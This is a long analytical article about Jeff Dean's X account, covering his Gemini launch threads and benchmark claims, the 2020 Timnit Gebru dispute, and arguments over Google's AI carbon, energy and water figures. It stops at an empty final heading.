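# Jeff Dean's X account as a voice of Google's AI research

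## The account and its launch threads

Jeff Dean is an American computer scientist who worked at Google from 1999 until August 2026. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, a colleague of more than two decades, built much of the software that lets Google spread a single job over thousands of machines, including MapReduce, which processes very large datasets, and Bigtable, which stores them. Dean was also the main designer of the first version of TensorFlow, a free software library for building neural networks.

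Dean became head of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, in 2012 and of the company's whole AI division in April 2018. His author page on Google's blog gives his title in the latter job as Senior Fellow and senior vice president for Google Research and AI. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. He also co-led the technical work on Gemini, the family of AI models that Google launched that December.

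Dean's account on X (Twitter until July 2023) had about 442,000 followers in June 2026. In April 2026 his profile began with two Google jobs, "Chief Scientist, Google DeepMind & Google Research" and "Gemini Lead", followed by the notice "Opinions stated here are my own, not those of Google." On Google's blog, Dean wrote openly for the company, signing yearly summaries of its research "on behalf of" the Google research community. His X posts often covered the same subjects, but the notice presented them as his own opinions.

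Most of those subjects were products and papers. Digg, a news site, used software to sort 180 of Dean's recent posts by topic. It put 41.6% under Gemini, 24.8% under research papers and 6.8% under TPUs (Tensor Processing Units, Google-designed chips for training and running AI models). Digg listed no category for AI safety or risk, but this is weak evidence about what Dean wrote. The three categories leave about 27% unaccounted for, a post about a Gemini model can discuss its safety testing, and the 180 posts cover only a recent part of the account's many years. None of the percentages matches a whole number of posts out of 180, so the software presumably weighted posts or split them between topics.

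### Gemini 1.0, December 2023

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, and Dean presented it the same day in a thread of 20 linked posts. Gemini's main rival was OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language).

One of his two main claims was that Gemini Ultra, the largest of three versions, led on 30 of 32 benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), Google's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind, gave the same count in *Introducing Gemini* on the company's blog. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), the model's technical report, breaks the count down by type: 10 of 12 tests of text and reasoning, 9 of 9 on images, 6 of 6 on video and 5 of 5 on speech.

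In a count of wins, a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. On HumanEval, which tests the writing of short Python programs, Ultra led by 74.4% to 67.0%. Ultra lost on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, by 87.8% to 95.3%. When the team gave Ultra a hundred more training steps on web extracts that matched HellaSwag's training questions, its score on a version of the test rose to 96.0%. A small amount of training on the right web pages could therefore change a score by more than most of the leads in the comparison.

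Dean's other claim was that Gemini scored over 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as law, history and medicine. The exact score was 90.04%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the exam, had estimated expert human performance at 89.8%, so the claim that Gemini had passed human experts was based on a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point.

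To reach 90%, the Gemini Team used its own procedure, called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. In chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ultra did this 32 times for each question. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted as the model's answer. Otherwise, Ultra gave its "greedy" answer, the most likely one when it responds without reasoning first. The team chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions set aside for tuning.

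They also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, and published the results in an appendix. Together with the report's main table, these give four ways of comparing the two models on MMLU:

| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
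| Uncertainty-routed, with 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher than Ultra under every other procedure. The new one raised Ultra's score six points above its score with greedy answers, but gave GPT-4 no gain beyond what it got from 32 reasoned answers. Ultra's gain was real. A jump that large is possible only if reasoning was right and the instant answer wrong on at least one question in twenty, and the reverse was true on at least another one in twenty. But the procedure required 32 reasoned answers per question, and a chatbot user gets one.

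The comparison most people saw used a different prompting method for each model. On its product page, Google set Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, which is the score after five worked examples, and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. The gap was 3.6 points, but it fell to 2.7 when both models used the new procedure, and Ultra was behind when both used any of the others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, noticed the mismatch at the time. He linked to Dean's thread, commenting that Dean was "bringing his best hype", and wrote that he treats the honesty of DeepMind's benchmark reporting as a sign of how committed it is to safety.

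The public could not test Ultra on launch day because Google was still running safety checks and planned a wider release for early 2024. Google instead put a version of the smaller Gemini Pro into Bard, its chatbot. Pro scored 79.1% on MMLU with eight reasoned answers per question. With five worked examples, it scored 71.8%, close to the 70% of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model.

A demonstration video called "Hands-on with Gemini" drew the worst criticism. It seemed to show the model watching a live scene and talking about it with a person. Fortune (2023), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explained that Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed the prompts. Android Authority noted that the disclaimer under the video mentioned only reduced delays and shortened answers. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, called the video "completely real" because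 the prompts and responses were genuine. Her defence did not address the speed and apparent grasp of live speech and video that had impressed people. On X, it was Oriol Vinyals, Dean's fellow technical lead, who replied to the interest in the video, pointing to a blog post for developers about how Google made it.

In the thread, Dean was in effect speaking for Google, whatever his profile said. The Gemini Team credited him and Vinyals with the technical direction of the whole project, and his headline numbers were the company's benchmark scores. But he did not simply copy the official post. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, Pichai and Hassabis gave Ultra 59.4%, while Dean gave 62.4%, the figure in the summary of the technical report. The higher score uses the most common of 32 answers, and the lower one uses a single answer. The difference is a small sign that Dean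 was working from the research paper rather than the press text, though the paper's figure was also more flattering.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024

Ten weeks later, on 15 February 2024, Dean presented Gemini 1.5 Pro in a thread of 17 posts. The news this time was the context length, which is how much material a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemini 1.0 could take in 32,000 tokens.

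Dean's headline figure was 10 million tokens, the context length Google had reached in its own research. Early testers could use up to 1 million, and Google planned 128,000 for the standard version. Dean gave all three numbers in the thread, but someone who read only the first post would have expected about 78 times the standard length. Google was more careful on its product page, where it called the long context an "experimental feature".

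The evidence for the 10-million-token figure came from a needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one short statement (the needle) in a very long text (the haystack) and asks the model to report it. The tester then repeats this with longer texts and with the needle at different depths, and records the hits and misses in a grid. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle nearly every time, even at 10 million tokens. This was an advance, because a model that loses track of the middle of a document cannot do much with a long one. But a needle usually stands out from the text around it, and a plain word search would find many of them. The test therefore shows that the model can retrieve a statement from any part of its input. It is much weaker evidence that the model can follow an argument through a thousand pages or combine facts from distant passages, which is what people want a long context for.

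The other result Dean highlighted, translation of Kalamang, was harder to dismiss. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so a model can't have learned much of it in training. Google's researchers put a Kalamang grammar and word list into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context and asked it to translate. From English into Kalamang, it scored 58.3, against 57.0 for a human who had learned from the same materials. The measure, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation.

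Unlike finding a needle, this task required the model to use hundreds of pages, and it could hardly translate at all without them. The human was a learner working from a book, so the result doesn't show how the model would compare with a fluent speaker. A lead of 1.3 points on a measure of shared spelling is slight, and a translation can share many letters with the reference and still get the meaning wrong. The score alone also doesn't show whether the model applied the rules in the grammar or mostly borrowed from the example sentences printed beside them. A fair reading is that the model did about as well as one diligent beginner, which was remarkable for 2024.

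Google has since replaced both models several times, but the two threads remain the fullest examples of how Dean used the account at a launch. In each, he explained the main results of a long technical report to several hundred thousand people, starting with the strongest number.

### Shorter threads and a harder year

Dean's thread for Gemini 2.5, in March 2025, was short by comparison. The public learned about much of Google's work on AI for science through the yearly research summaries instead. The 2024 summary, which Dean signed with Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, included AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Several people signed these summaries, which described what "we" at Google had done, so they don't raise the same doubt as the account.

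By 2026 Dean's launch posts could be more personal. On 22 April Google announced two new chips, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i, at its Cloud Next conference. Dean (2026) posted about them the following day and linked to the company's blog post for details. He wrote that he had enjoyed discussing the chips with Amin Vahdat, a Google colleague, and the hosts of the podcast Acquired, then introduced "some particular things I'm excited about" in a thread. A copy of the post made about three hours later shows 13,800 views, about one for every 32 followers. Google had already announced the chips, and Dean added his own selection of details and his enthusiasm, which fits the notice in his profile better than the Gemini 1.0 thread did. He also had expertise in chips and had been in a long public dispute over AlphaChip, Google's AI method for laying them out.

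Gemini 3 had beaten its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI had declared an internal emergency over it, but Google's models ran into trouble in 2026. Google unveiled its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May and promised it for June. According to Nolan (2026), in Fortune's account of Google DeepMind's year, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, the company missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model when August began. Three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritize coding. Google replied that the model was in testing, and accepted that it had to improve at coding and at agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In one week in June, Google also lost Noam Shazeer, who led Gemini with Dean and Vinyals, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

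The April post came before Google set the deadlines it later missed, so it would be unfair to read it as a distraction from the delays. The chips were also a real strength. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do well overall without the best model, because it owns everything from the chips to the applications. The problem is with launch threads themselves, which present something on the day it comes out, so a model that isn't released gets no thread. Somebody who followed Google's progress mainly through these threads would have seen each success in detail but could have noticed a delay only from the lack of a thread.

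### The departure

On 5 August 2026 Google published messages to its staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start an independent company with Ghemawat. The company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form. Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, joined Dean and Ghemawat.

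Dean announced the news himself the same day, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2026) collected. "Tomorrow will be my last day at Google after 27 years," he wrote, and he shared part of a farewell note to colleagues. Other posts said that the new company would "automate the experimental loop", starting with machine learning research, and that it was looking for an office and a founding team. For about a day, Dean was using the account to recruit for another firm while he was still Google's chief scientist. These posts were more plainly on his own behalf than any before them, but they also suited Google to some extent, because Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and, as GeekWire reported, will supply its computing power for at least the first year.

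The timing invited speculation because Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on the same day. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) discussed both moves in the context of the delayed model and the run of departures. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*). Other employees had resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, but Dean gave The New York Times a different reason. He said a privately held company could make decisions that did not serve its narrow financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

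No one person took over all of Dean's job. Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rather than of Google itself. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the lab's daily work and of Gemini. Gemini's three technical leads had by then all left within about two months. Dean has since changed his X profile, which had named him as Google's chief scientist and a leader of Gemini.

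## Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, 2020

On 7 July 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States, Dean published a thread of 24 posts about exclusion in AI research. He wrote that too many people in the field saw those who were different as people to be "belittled, demeaned, harassed, gaslit". Neowin's *Head of Google AI talks about the lack of inclusiveness in AI* summarised the rest of the thread, in which Dean wrote that white people were disproportionately responsible and that others should call the behaviour what it was. He cited a count of only 13 Black computer science PhD graduates in the United States in 2019, about 1% of the field's total. He also praised Gender Shades, a study that found racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition, and admitted that Google too had room for improvement.

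Dean was not presenting a product and was gently criticising his own employer, so the thread reads more as his own view than as Google's. But he ran the division he was writing about, and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, worked in it. Five months later she posted that Dean had fired her.

### Gebru and the Stochastic Parrots paper

Gebru is a computer scientist who grew up in Ethiopia, came to the United States as a refugee and earned her doctorate at Stanford. In Gender Shades (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, tested services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but misclassified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. Gebru also co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers.

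Dean helped recruit Gebru. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, an investigation for WIRED (Simonite, 2021), describes how, at the first Black in AI workshop in December 2017, Dean and Samy Bengio, another senior Google Brain researcher, suggested that she join Google. She arrived in September 2018 to co-lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The two were soon taking complaints to Dean about how Google treated women, so he and Gebru had a history of difficult meetings well before the paper.

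She began that paper in September 2020 with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell, three others from the Google team and one of Bender's students joined them. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They used the term "stochastic parrot" for a program that puts words together by probability and, like a real parrot, without reference to their meaning.

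The paper reported no new experiments. It drew on 128 references to describe four risks, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised from a draft:

- Training large models costs so much money and electricity that rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
- Developers collect more text from the internet than anyone can check, so racist and sexist language gets in. Countries and groups with little internet access are barely present in it.
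- Work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might understand language, or learn from smaller and better-chosen data.
- Fluent text fools people. Machine translation can also go wrong without anyone intending it: Facebook's software once turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested him.

Google had a commercial interest in the subject because BERT, its large language model, helped run its search engine. Dean had presented that use of BERT to journalists in October 2019. When one of them asked whether it might learn sexist language, he cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. Gebru told him about the paper in October 2020, and he replied that it was "definitely not my area of expertise" but that he would learn from reading it.

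### October to December 2020

Google reviews its researchers' papers before they go to a conference or journal. Gebru submitted her paper for review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president who reported to Dean, summoned Gebru to a video meeting and told her to retract the paper, or take the Google authors' names off it, by 27 November. Kacholia gave Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of the paper's supposed flaws to read aloud to her but not send. He read it to her on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day. By Gebru's account, the list contained no specific edits, but included complaints that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually". Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply the next day. On 30 November Kacholia asked for confirmation that the paper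 would be retracted or the names removed.

On 1 December Gebru emailed Kacholia, offering to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. She said she would otherwise leave once she had had time to prepare her team. She also emailed Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, describing the review, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held the leadership to account.

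Kacholia replied to Gebru on 2 December, refusing the conditions and writing that Google was "accepting your resignation". She made it effective that day because, she wrote, parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru posted the message, and Heavy reprinted it in *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*.

"I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies," Gebru posted that night, in a thread quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020). She clarified in later posts that nobody had used the word "fired" and that the message had come from Kacholia. She had inferred Dean's part from his position, because she could not imagine Kacholia acting without his approval.

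### Dean's email as Google's answer

Dean emailed Google's researchers on 3 December. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed his message in full below Gebru's email to the mailing list. He made three main points:

- Gebru's team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers.
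- A "cross functional team" had then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased.
- Gebru had set conditions for staying, among them the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. Google could not meet them and accepted "her decision to resign".

Google used this email as its public answer almost at once. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, reported that the company referred Fortune to the leaked copy on the day Dean sent it. On 4 December Dean put the email online himself. Chapman (2020), in *Backlash at Google over Black researcher's firing*, reported that Google pointed the news agency AFP to this public version when asked for comment. The public text also contained more than Platformer's copy. AFP quoted a line from it about "important gaps"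 that had made Google unwilling to put its name on the paper.

Google made Dean's post a company statement by using it to answer the press, even though his profile carried a notice about personal opinions. But Dean was also defending his own conduct. He wrote that he "and Megan" had made the decision about the paper, and their judgement was in dispute.

### Testing the two accounts

Dean was right that the paper reached the reviewers late, since the dates in Vice's account match his. But he also wrote that the paper had been approved, without saying by whom, and the objections came about six weeks after that. Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind an open letter supporting Gebru, published internal figures suggesting that such lateness was normal. Most approvals came just before the deadline, and 41% came after it. If the figures are right, Google seldom enforced the rule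 that Dean cited.

Gebru's complaint about secrecy holds up well. Dean wrote that the authors "were given feedback", while she described a confidential document whose writers she could not know. Both accounts can be true, because Bengio had read the document to her. Dean's email supports her on the main point, because he listed "the exact feedback" among her demands, and she would hardly have demanded it if she had it. Google later told Simonite that managers had feared she would spread the comments within the company.

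It is harder to say whether the review was unusual. Dean called it "our regular process". Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, posted that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dave and Dastin of Reuters found that Google had added an extra round of review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June 2020. This extra round might explain why Dean and Le Roux described the process so differently, but not why Gebru could not see the comments.

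Neither email can show whether the paper neglected relevant research. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned some work on smaller models and on measuring bias but argued that this work was not enough. Bender said she was open to adding references. The conference later accepted the paper. Dean may have been right about particular omissions, but authors usually fix those by revising, and Gebru had asked in writing how to revise.

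Dean also overstated what Gebru had told the mailing list, writing that she had urged staff to stop work on diversity programmes. She had told them to stop writing documents and had dismissed hiring targets and mentoring as useless, but she also recommended holding leaders to account and seeking outside pressure. Someone who read only Dean's email would not have known that she was arguing for different tactics.

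The most important document for deciding whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed, her email to Kacholia, is missing. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that it had not been published. Dean and Gebru nevertheless agree on much of what it said. Dean wrote that she would "leave Google and work on an end date" if Google refused her demands, and she told Bloomberg that she had said she would resign after a transition period. In her posts, she insisted that she had not resigned and had meant to discuss the matter after her holiday. She had therefore offered to leave at a later date if Google did not meet her demands, and Google rejected them and chose the date itself.

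The word "resignation" therefore describes only part of what happened. Kacholia's message shows that Google ended Gebru's employment immediately because of her mailing-list email. Dean told staff about the email and the departure, but not that Google had hastened her departure because of the email. Vice added that California law treats a worker as fired if she gives a date for leaving and the employer then dismisses her at once. That would favour Gebru, although Dean's paraphrase suggests that she had only proposed agreeing on a date.

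Gebru's claim of retaliation is partly proven, because Google did act against her for what she wrote to colleagues. The documents don't show whether it also wanted to suppress criticism of a profitable technology, or whether it would have treated a white man differently. Simonite could not establish who first decided to block the paper. One employee told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, which fits Gebru's suspicion but isn't evidence about this paper.

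### The aftermath

The open letter called on Dean and the others involved to explain their decision to the Ethical AI team. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google staff, had signed by mid-morning in California on 4 December. AFP counted nearly 3,300 names that day, including about 1,400 Google employees. By 9 December the total had passed 5,300, including over 2,200 from Google, Kahn (2020) reported in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*. Google was still referring reporters to Dean's email.

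That day Sundar Pichai wrote to the whole company. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) reported that he was sorry Gebru's departure had "led some in our community to question their place at Google". He promised an inquiry. Gebru replied on X that Pichai was sorry for how it had played out but not for what Google had done to her. A week later, researchers in Google's AI division demanded that Kacholia be removed from their management chain. In a letter reported by Fortune (2020), they wrote, "We have lost trust in her as a leader."

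On 12 January 2021 Dean posted a thread that listed Responsible AI, Google's term for its work on fairness and related problems, among the company's achievements. The claim may still have been accurate, since Google said that hundreds of people did such work and the Ethical AI team had about a dozen members. But Gebru, one of that team's two leaders, was gone, and eight days later Google suspended the other, Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February for taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021).

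Dean apologised on the same day. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," he told staff in an internal memo, published in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). NDTV pointed out that he did not apologise directly to Gebru. Google did not release the findings of its inquiry. Dean had posted his criticism of her paper online, but the public saw his apology through the press.

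Alongside the memo, Google tied vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, set new procedures for sensitive departures and promised a simpler process for publishing research. It had just put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who would report to Dean, according to Grant and Bass (2021). Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial subjects. Papers like Stochastic Parrots would therefore face tighter review, even if the process became simpler for others.

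In May 2021 Dean admitted to CNET that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Gebru, by then raising money for an independent research institute, told Simonite that a friend had been right to warn her that Google was impossible to change.

The damage showed in the replies to Dean's posts. In July 2021 he invited students from "historically marginalized groups" to apply for a Google mentoring programme, and dozens of AI experts replied angrily, according to Business Insider. Ali Alkhatib, who ran a data ethics centre at the University of San Francisco, asked how Dean could expect anyone to send him students after he had "fired Timnit and then Margaret". Gebru asked whether he had seen Google's latest diversity report. His critics held him personally responsible for the company's record. In February 2025 Google dropped its diversity hiring goals, Carrier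 Management (2025) reported.

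## Disputes over Google's numbers: energy use and chip design

The Stochastic Parrots paper based part of its argument about energy on an estimate that Dean repeatedly disputed on X. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published the estimate in 2019 in "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP". They had estimated the emissions of a Google project from outside the company, while Dean could respond with Google's own measurements. He was in the same position in two later disputes, over Gemini's energy use and over AlphaChip.

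### The Evolved Transformer

Google's researchers found the Evolved Transformer, a design for language models, through neural architecture search, in which a program builds thousands of trial models, trains each one for a while and keeps the most promising. Strubell's team estimated that this search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The comparison with cars spread widely.

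Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate. Dean and the people who had run the search were among the paper's authors.

Most of the difference came from a misreading of how the search worked. Strubell's team assumed that Google had trained the trial models at full size. Google had used a smaller model and given it an eighth as much text at each step, so one chip could do the work that the estimate assigned to eight. Each step also took less than half as long. These corrections lower the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

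The remaining factor, a little under 5, came from the hardware and the data centre. Strubell's team had assumed P100 chips, a common Nvidia model, in an average American data centre. Google ran the search on its own TPUs in Georgia.

| | 2019 estimate | Google's search | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per trial model | 8 | 1 | 8 times lower |
| Hours per training step | 0.00028 | 0.00012 | 2.3 times lower |
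| Type of chip | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3 times lower |
| Total electricity per unit used by the computers | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times lower |
| Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | 2% higher |

The first two rows correct a mistake in a way that the last three do not. Strubell's team had asked what the search would emit in a typical data centre, and their answer was 18.7 times too high. Patterson and colleagues drew this distinction themselves and used the figure of 88 only for efficient organisations like Google. Quoting only the 88 makes the error look almost five times as large as it was.

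Dean repeatedly brought up the error on X. After one of his threads, Strubell replied in 11 posts, granting that his numbers were "technically more correct than mine" but saying the 2019 estimate was reasonable given the information available at the time. Strubell wrote that the correction had depended mainly on Google's private data, such as the carbon intensity of the data centre.

That defence applies to only the smaller part of the gap. Carbon intensity was a poor example, since Google's figure was slightly worse than the average Strubell's team had used. Google's published paper on the search had already reported the smaller model and the smaller amount of text per step, which together accounted for most of the gap. Both details were easy to miss, and Patterson and colleagues admitted that a reader would have had to piece them together from several subsections. An outsider can recalculate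 the factor of 18.7 from published papers, but has to trust Google for how much power its chips drew and how long the search ran.

Dean's persistence is easier to understand given how others misread the figure. In *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, Patterson (2022) complained that some later papers had treated the emissions from the search as those from training one model. Google runs such a search once and can reuse the design many times. Training the Evolved Transformer itself emitted 2.4 kg, roughly 120,000 times less than the figure being cited.

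Strubell objected less to the correction than to how often Dean made it and who was making it. Strubell had been a graduate student when the paper came out and then worked part-time at Google, where Dean ran the AI division. Strubell wrote that dealings there with Dean and David Patterson, the correction's lead author, had been "quite unnerving" and had contributed to a decision to leave. Strubell gave no details, so outsiders cannot assess that part of the complaint.

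Strubell also argued that Dean was drawing attention to an old number while models grew, and Google's own paper supports that argument. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the estimate that Dean was attacking. The estimate of 284 tonnes was wrong for the Evolved Transformer, but it was not an absurd amount for a large AI project. Dean's posts defended both his own paper and his employer's reputation, and they could do so without an official request from Google.

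### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Dean posted that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. He added that the energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. The numbers came from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Dean co-wrote. He and Amin Vahdat also signed the company's announcement, so he was almost certainly speaking for Google.

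The paper was a real step forward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query two months earlier without explaining how he got it. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, called Google's estimate the most transparent yet from a big AI company. It breaks down as follows:

- The AI chips that process the prompt use 0.14 watt-hours.
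- The processors and memory of the machines that host those chips use 0.06.
- Machines that stand idle in case of a surge in demand or a failure use 0.02.
- Cooling, power conversion and other data centre overhead use 0.02.

Many earlier studies had counted only the energy used by the chips. If Google had used that method and included only its most efficient data centres, it would have reported 0.10 watt-hours instead of the higher figure it chose to publish.

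The estimate by Elsworth and colleagues left out networks outside Google's data centres, users' devices, data storage and model training. Training is probably the largest of these. Patterson had reported that it used two-fifths of Google's machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021. Google gave no training figures for Gemini, whereas the French company Mistral had estimated 20.4 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide for its Large 2 model, as PC Gamer pointed out. Google's estimate also covers only text prompts, not image or video generation.

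#### What a median can't show

Half of all prompts use less energy than the median and half use more, but the median does not depend on how much more. Suppose that 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten, which involve long documents or a lot of reasoning, use 3.2 each. Multiplying the median of 0.24 by 100 gives 24 watt-hours, but the real total is 53.6, and the other ten account for 60% of it. If those ten used twice as much energy, the total would rise to 85.6 and the median would not change.

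The example is invented, but the proportions are plausible. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts people typed underestimated the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because one prompt can set off several hidden calls to a model. Garland and Heneghan had to assume what kinds of models and tasks were involved, so the exact factor is uncertain, but they had good reason to expect a large one.

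Elsworth and colleagues based Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours on average energy use for each model, not on measurements of individual prompts. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini apps, ranked the models from least to most demanding, and counted through the prompts in that order until they reached the halfway point. The 0.24 watt-hours is the average for the model that served the prompt at that point, so it would be the same even if the more demanding models used far more energy.

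Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median is a sensible way to show how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but readers need the average to work out total energy use. Google had measured both the total energy and the number of prompts but published neither.

Elsworth and colleagues credited a factor of 23 in the 33-fold fall to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The better models included smaller ones, such as Gemini Flash, trained to imitate larger ones. Some of the fall may therefore have come from a smaller model taking over the middle of the ranking, rather than from the same model needing less energy. Google said that the quality of the answers had still risen.

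A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours also means that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. In 2023, Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, had estimated 3 watt-hours for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models came from different companies, but the comparison suggests that outside estimates were not wildly high for their time. In its announcement, Google compared its 2025 figure with "many public estimates", some of which were for much older systems.

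#### Water and carbon

Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, in The Verge, reported objections from two of the critics, De Vries-Gao and Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. Google had counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power plants use to generate its electricity. It had then compared its figure of 0.26 millilitres with an estimate that included both, of up to 50 millilitres, from a paper Ren co-wrote.

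The water used to generate electricity, which Google's figure leaves out, is most of the total. de Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, found that Meta was the only large technology company he examined that reported this water use, at 3.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. If Google's electricity needed the same amount, each median prompt would use another 0.94 millilitres, for a total of 1.2 millilitres, or about 24 drops. Ren was right that the comparison was unfair, but even the fuller figure is far below 50 millilitres, which was for longer answers from GPT-3.

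ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Google called the Riverside research "flawed" and said that broad assumptions suited rough estimates but not precise comparisons. The blog Live in the Future quotes another reason, which is that Google does not fully control how much water power plants use. But Google counted the plants' emissions, which it doesn't control either.

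The other objection was to how Google counted emissions. Google used market-based accounting, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. Location-based accounting uses the actual mix of power on the local grid. Ren and de Vries-Gao said Google should have published both figures, as the main international standard for reporting emissions requires. Ren told Calma that Google was "hiding the critical information".

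On carbon, that accusation goes too far. Masley objected in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that it made Google sound deliberately secretive. The paper does give the number needed to redo the calculation. Google's electricity produced 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024 by market-based accounting and 345 by location-based accounting. Switching from the first to the second raises the emissions of a median prompt from 0.03 grams to about 0.09, which is still small. Most of the improvement over the year remains, because it came from using less energy.

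A Google spokesperson told Calma that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but declined to answer other questions on the record. Vahdat and Dean (2025) had acknowledged in footnotes to *How much energy does Google’s AI use?* that no independent party had verified the data and that the findings did not represent every Gemini prompt.

#### Google's totals

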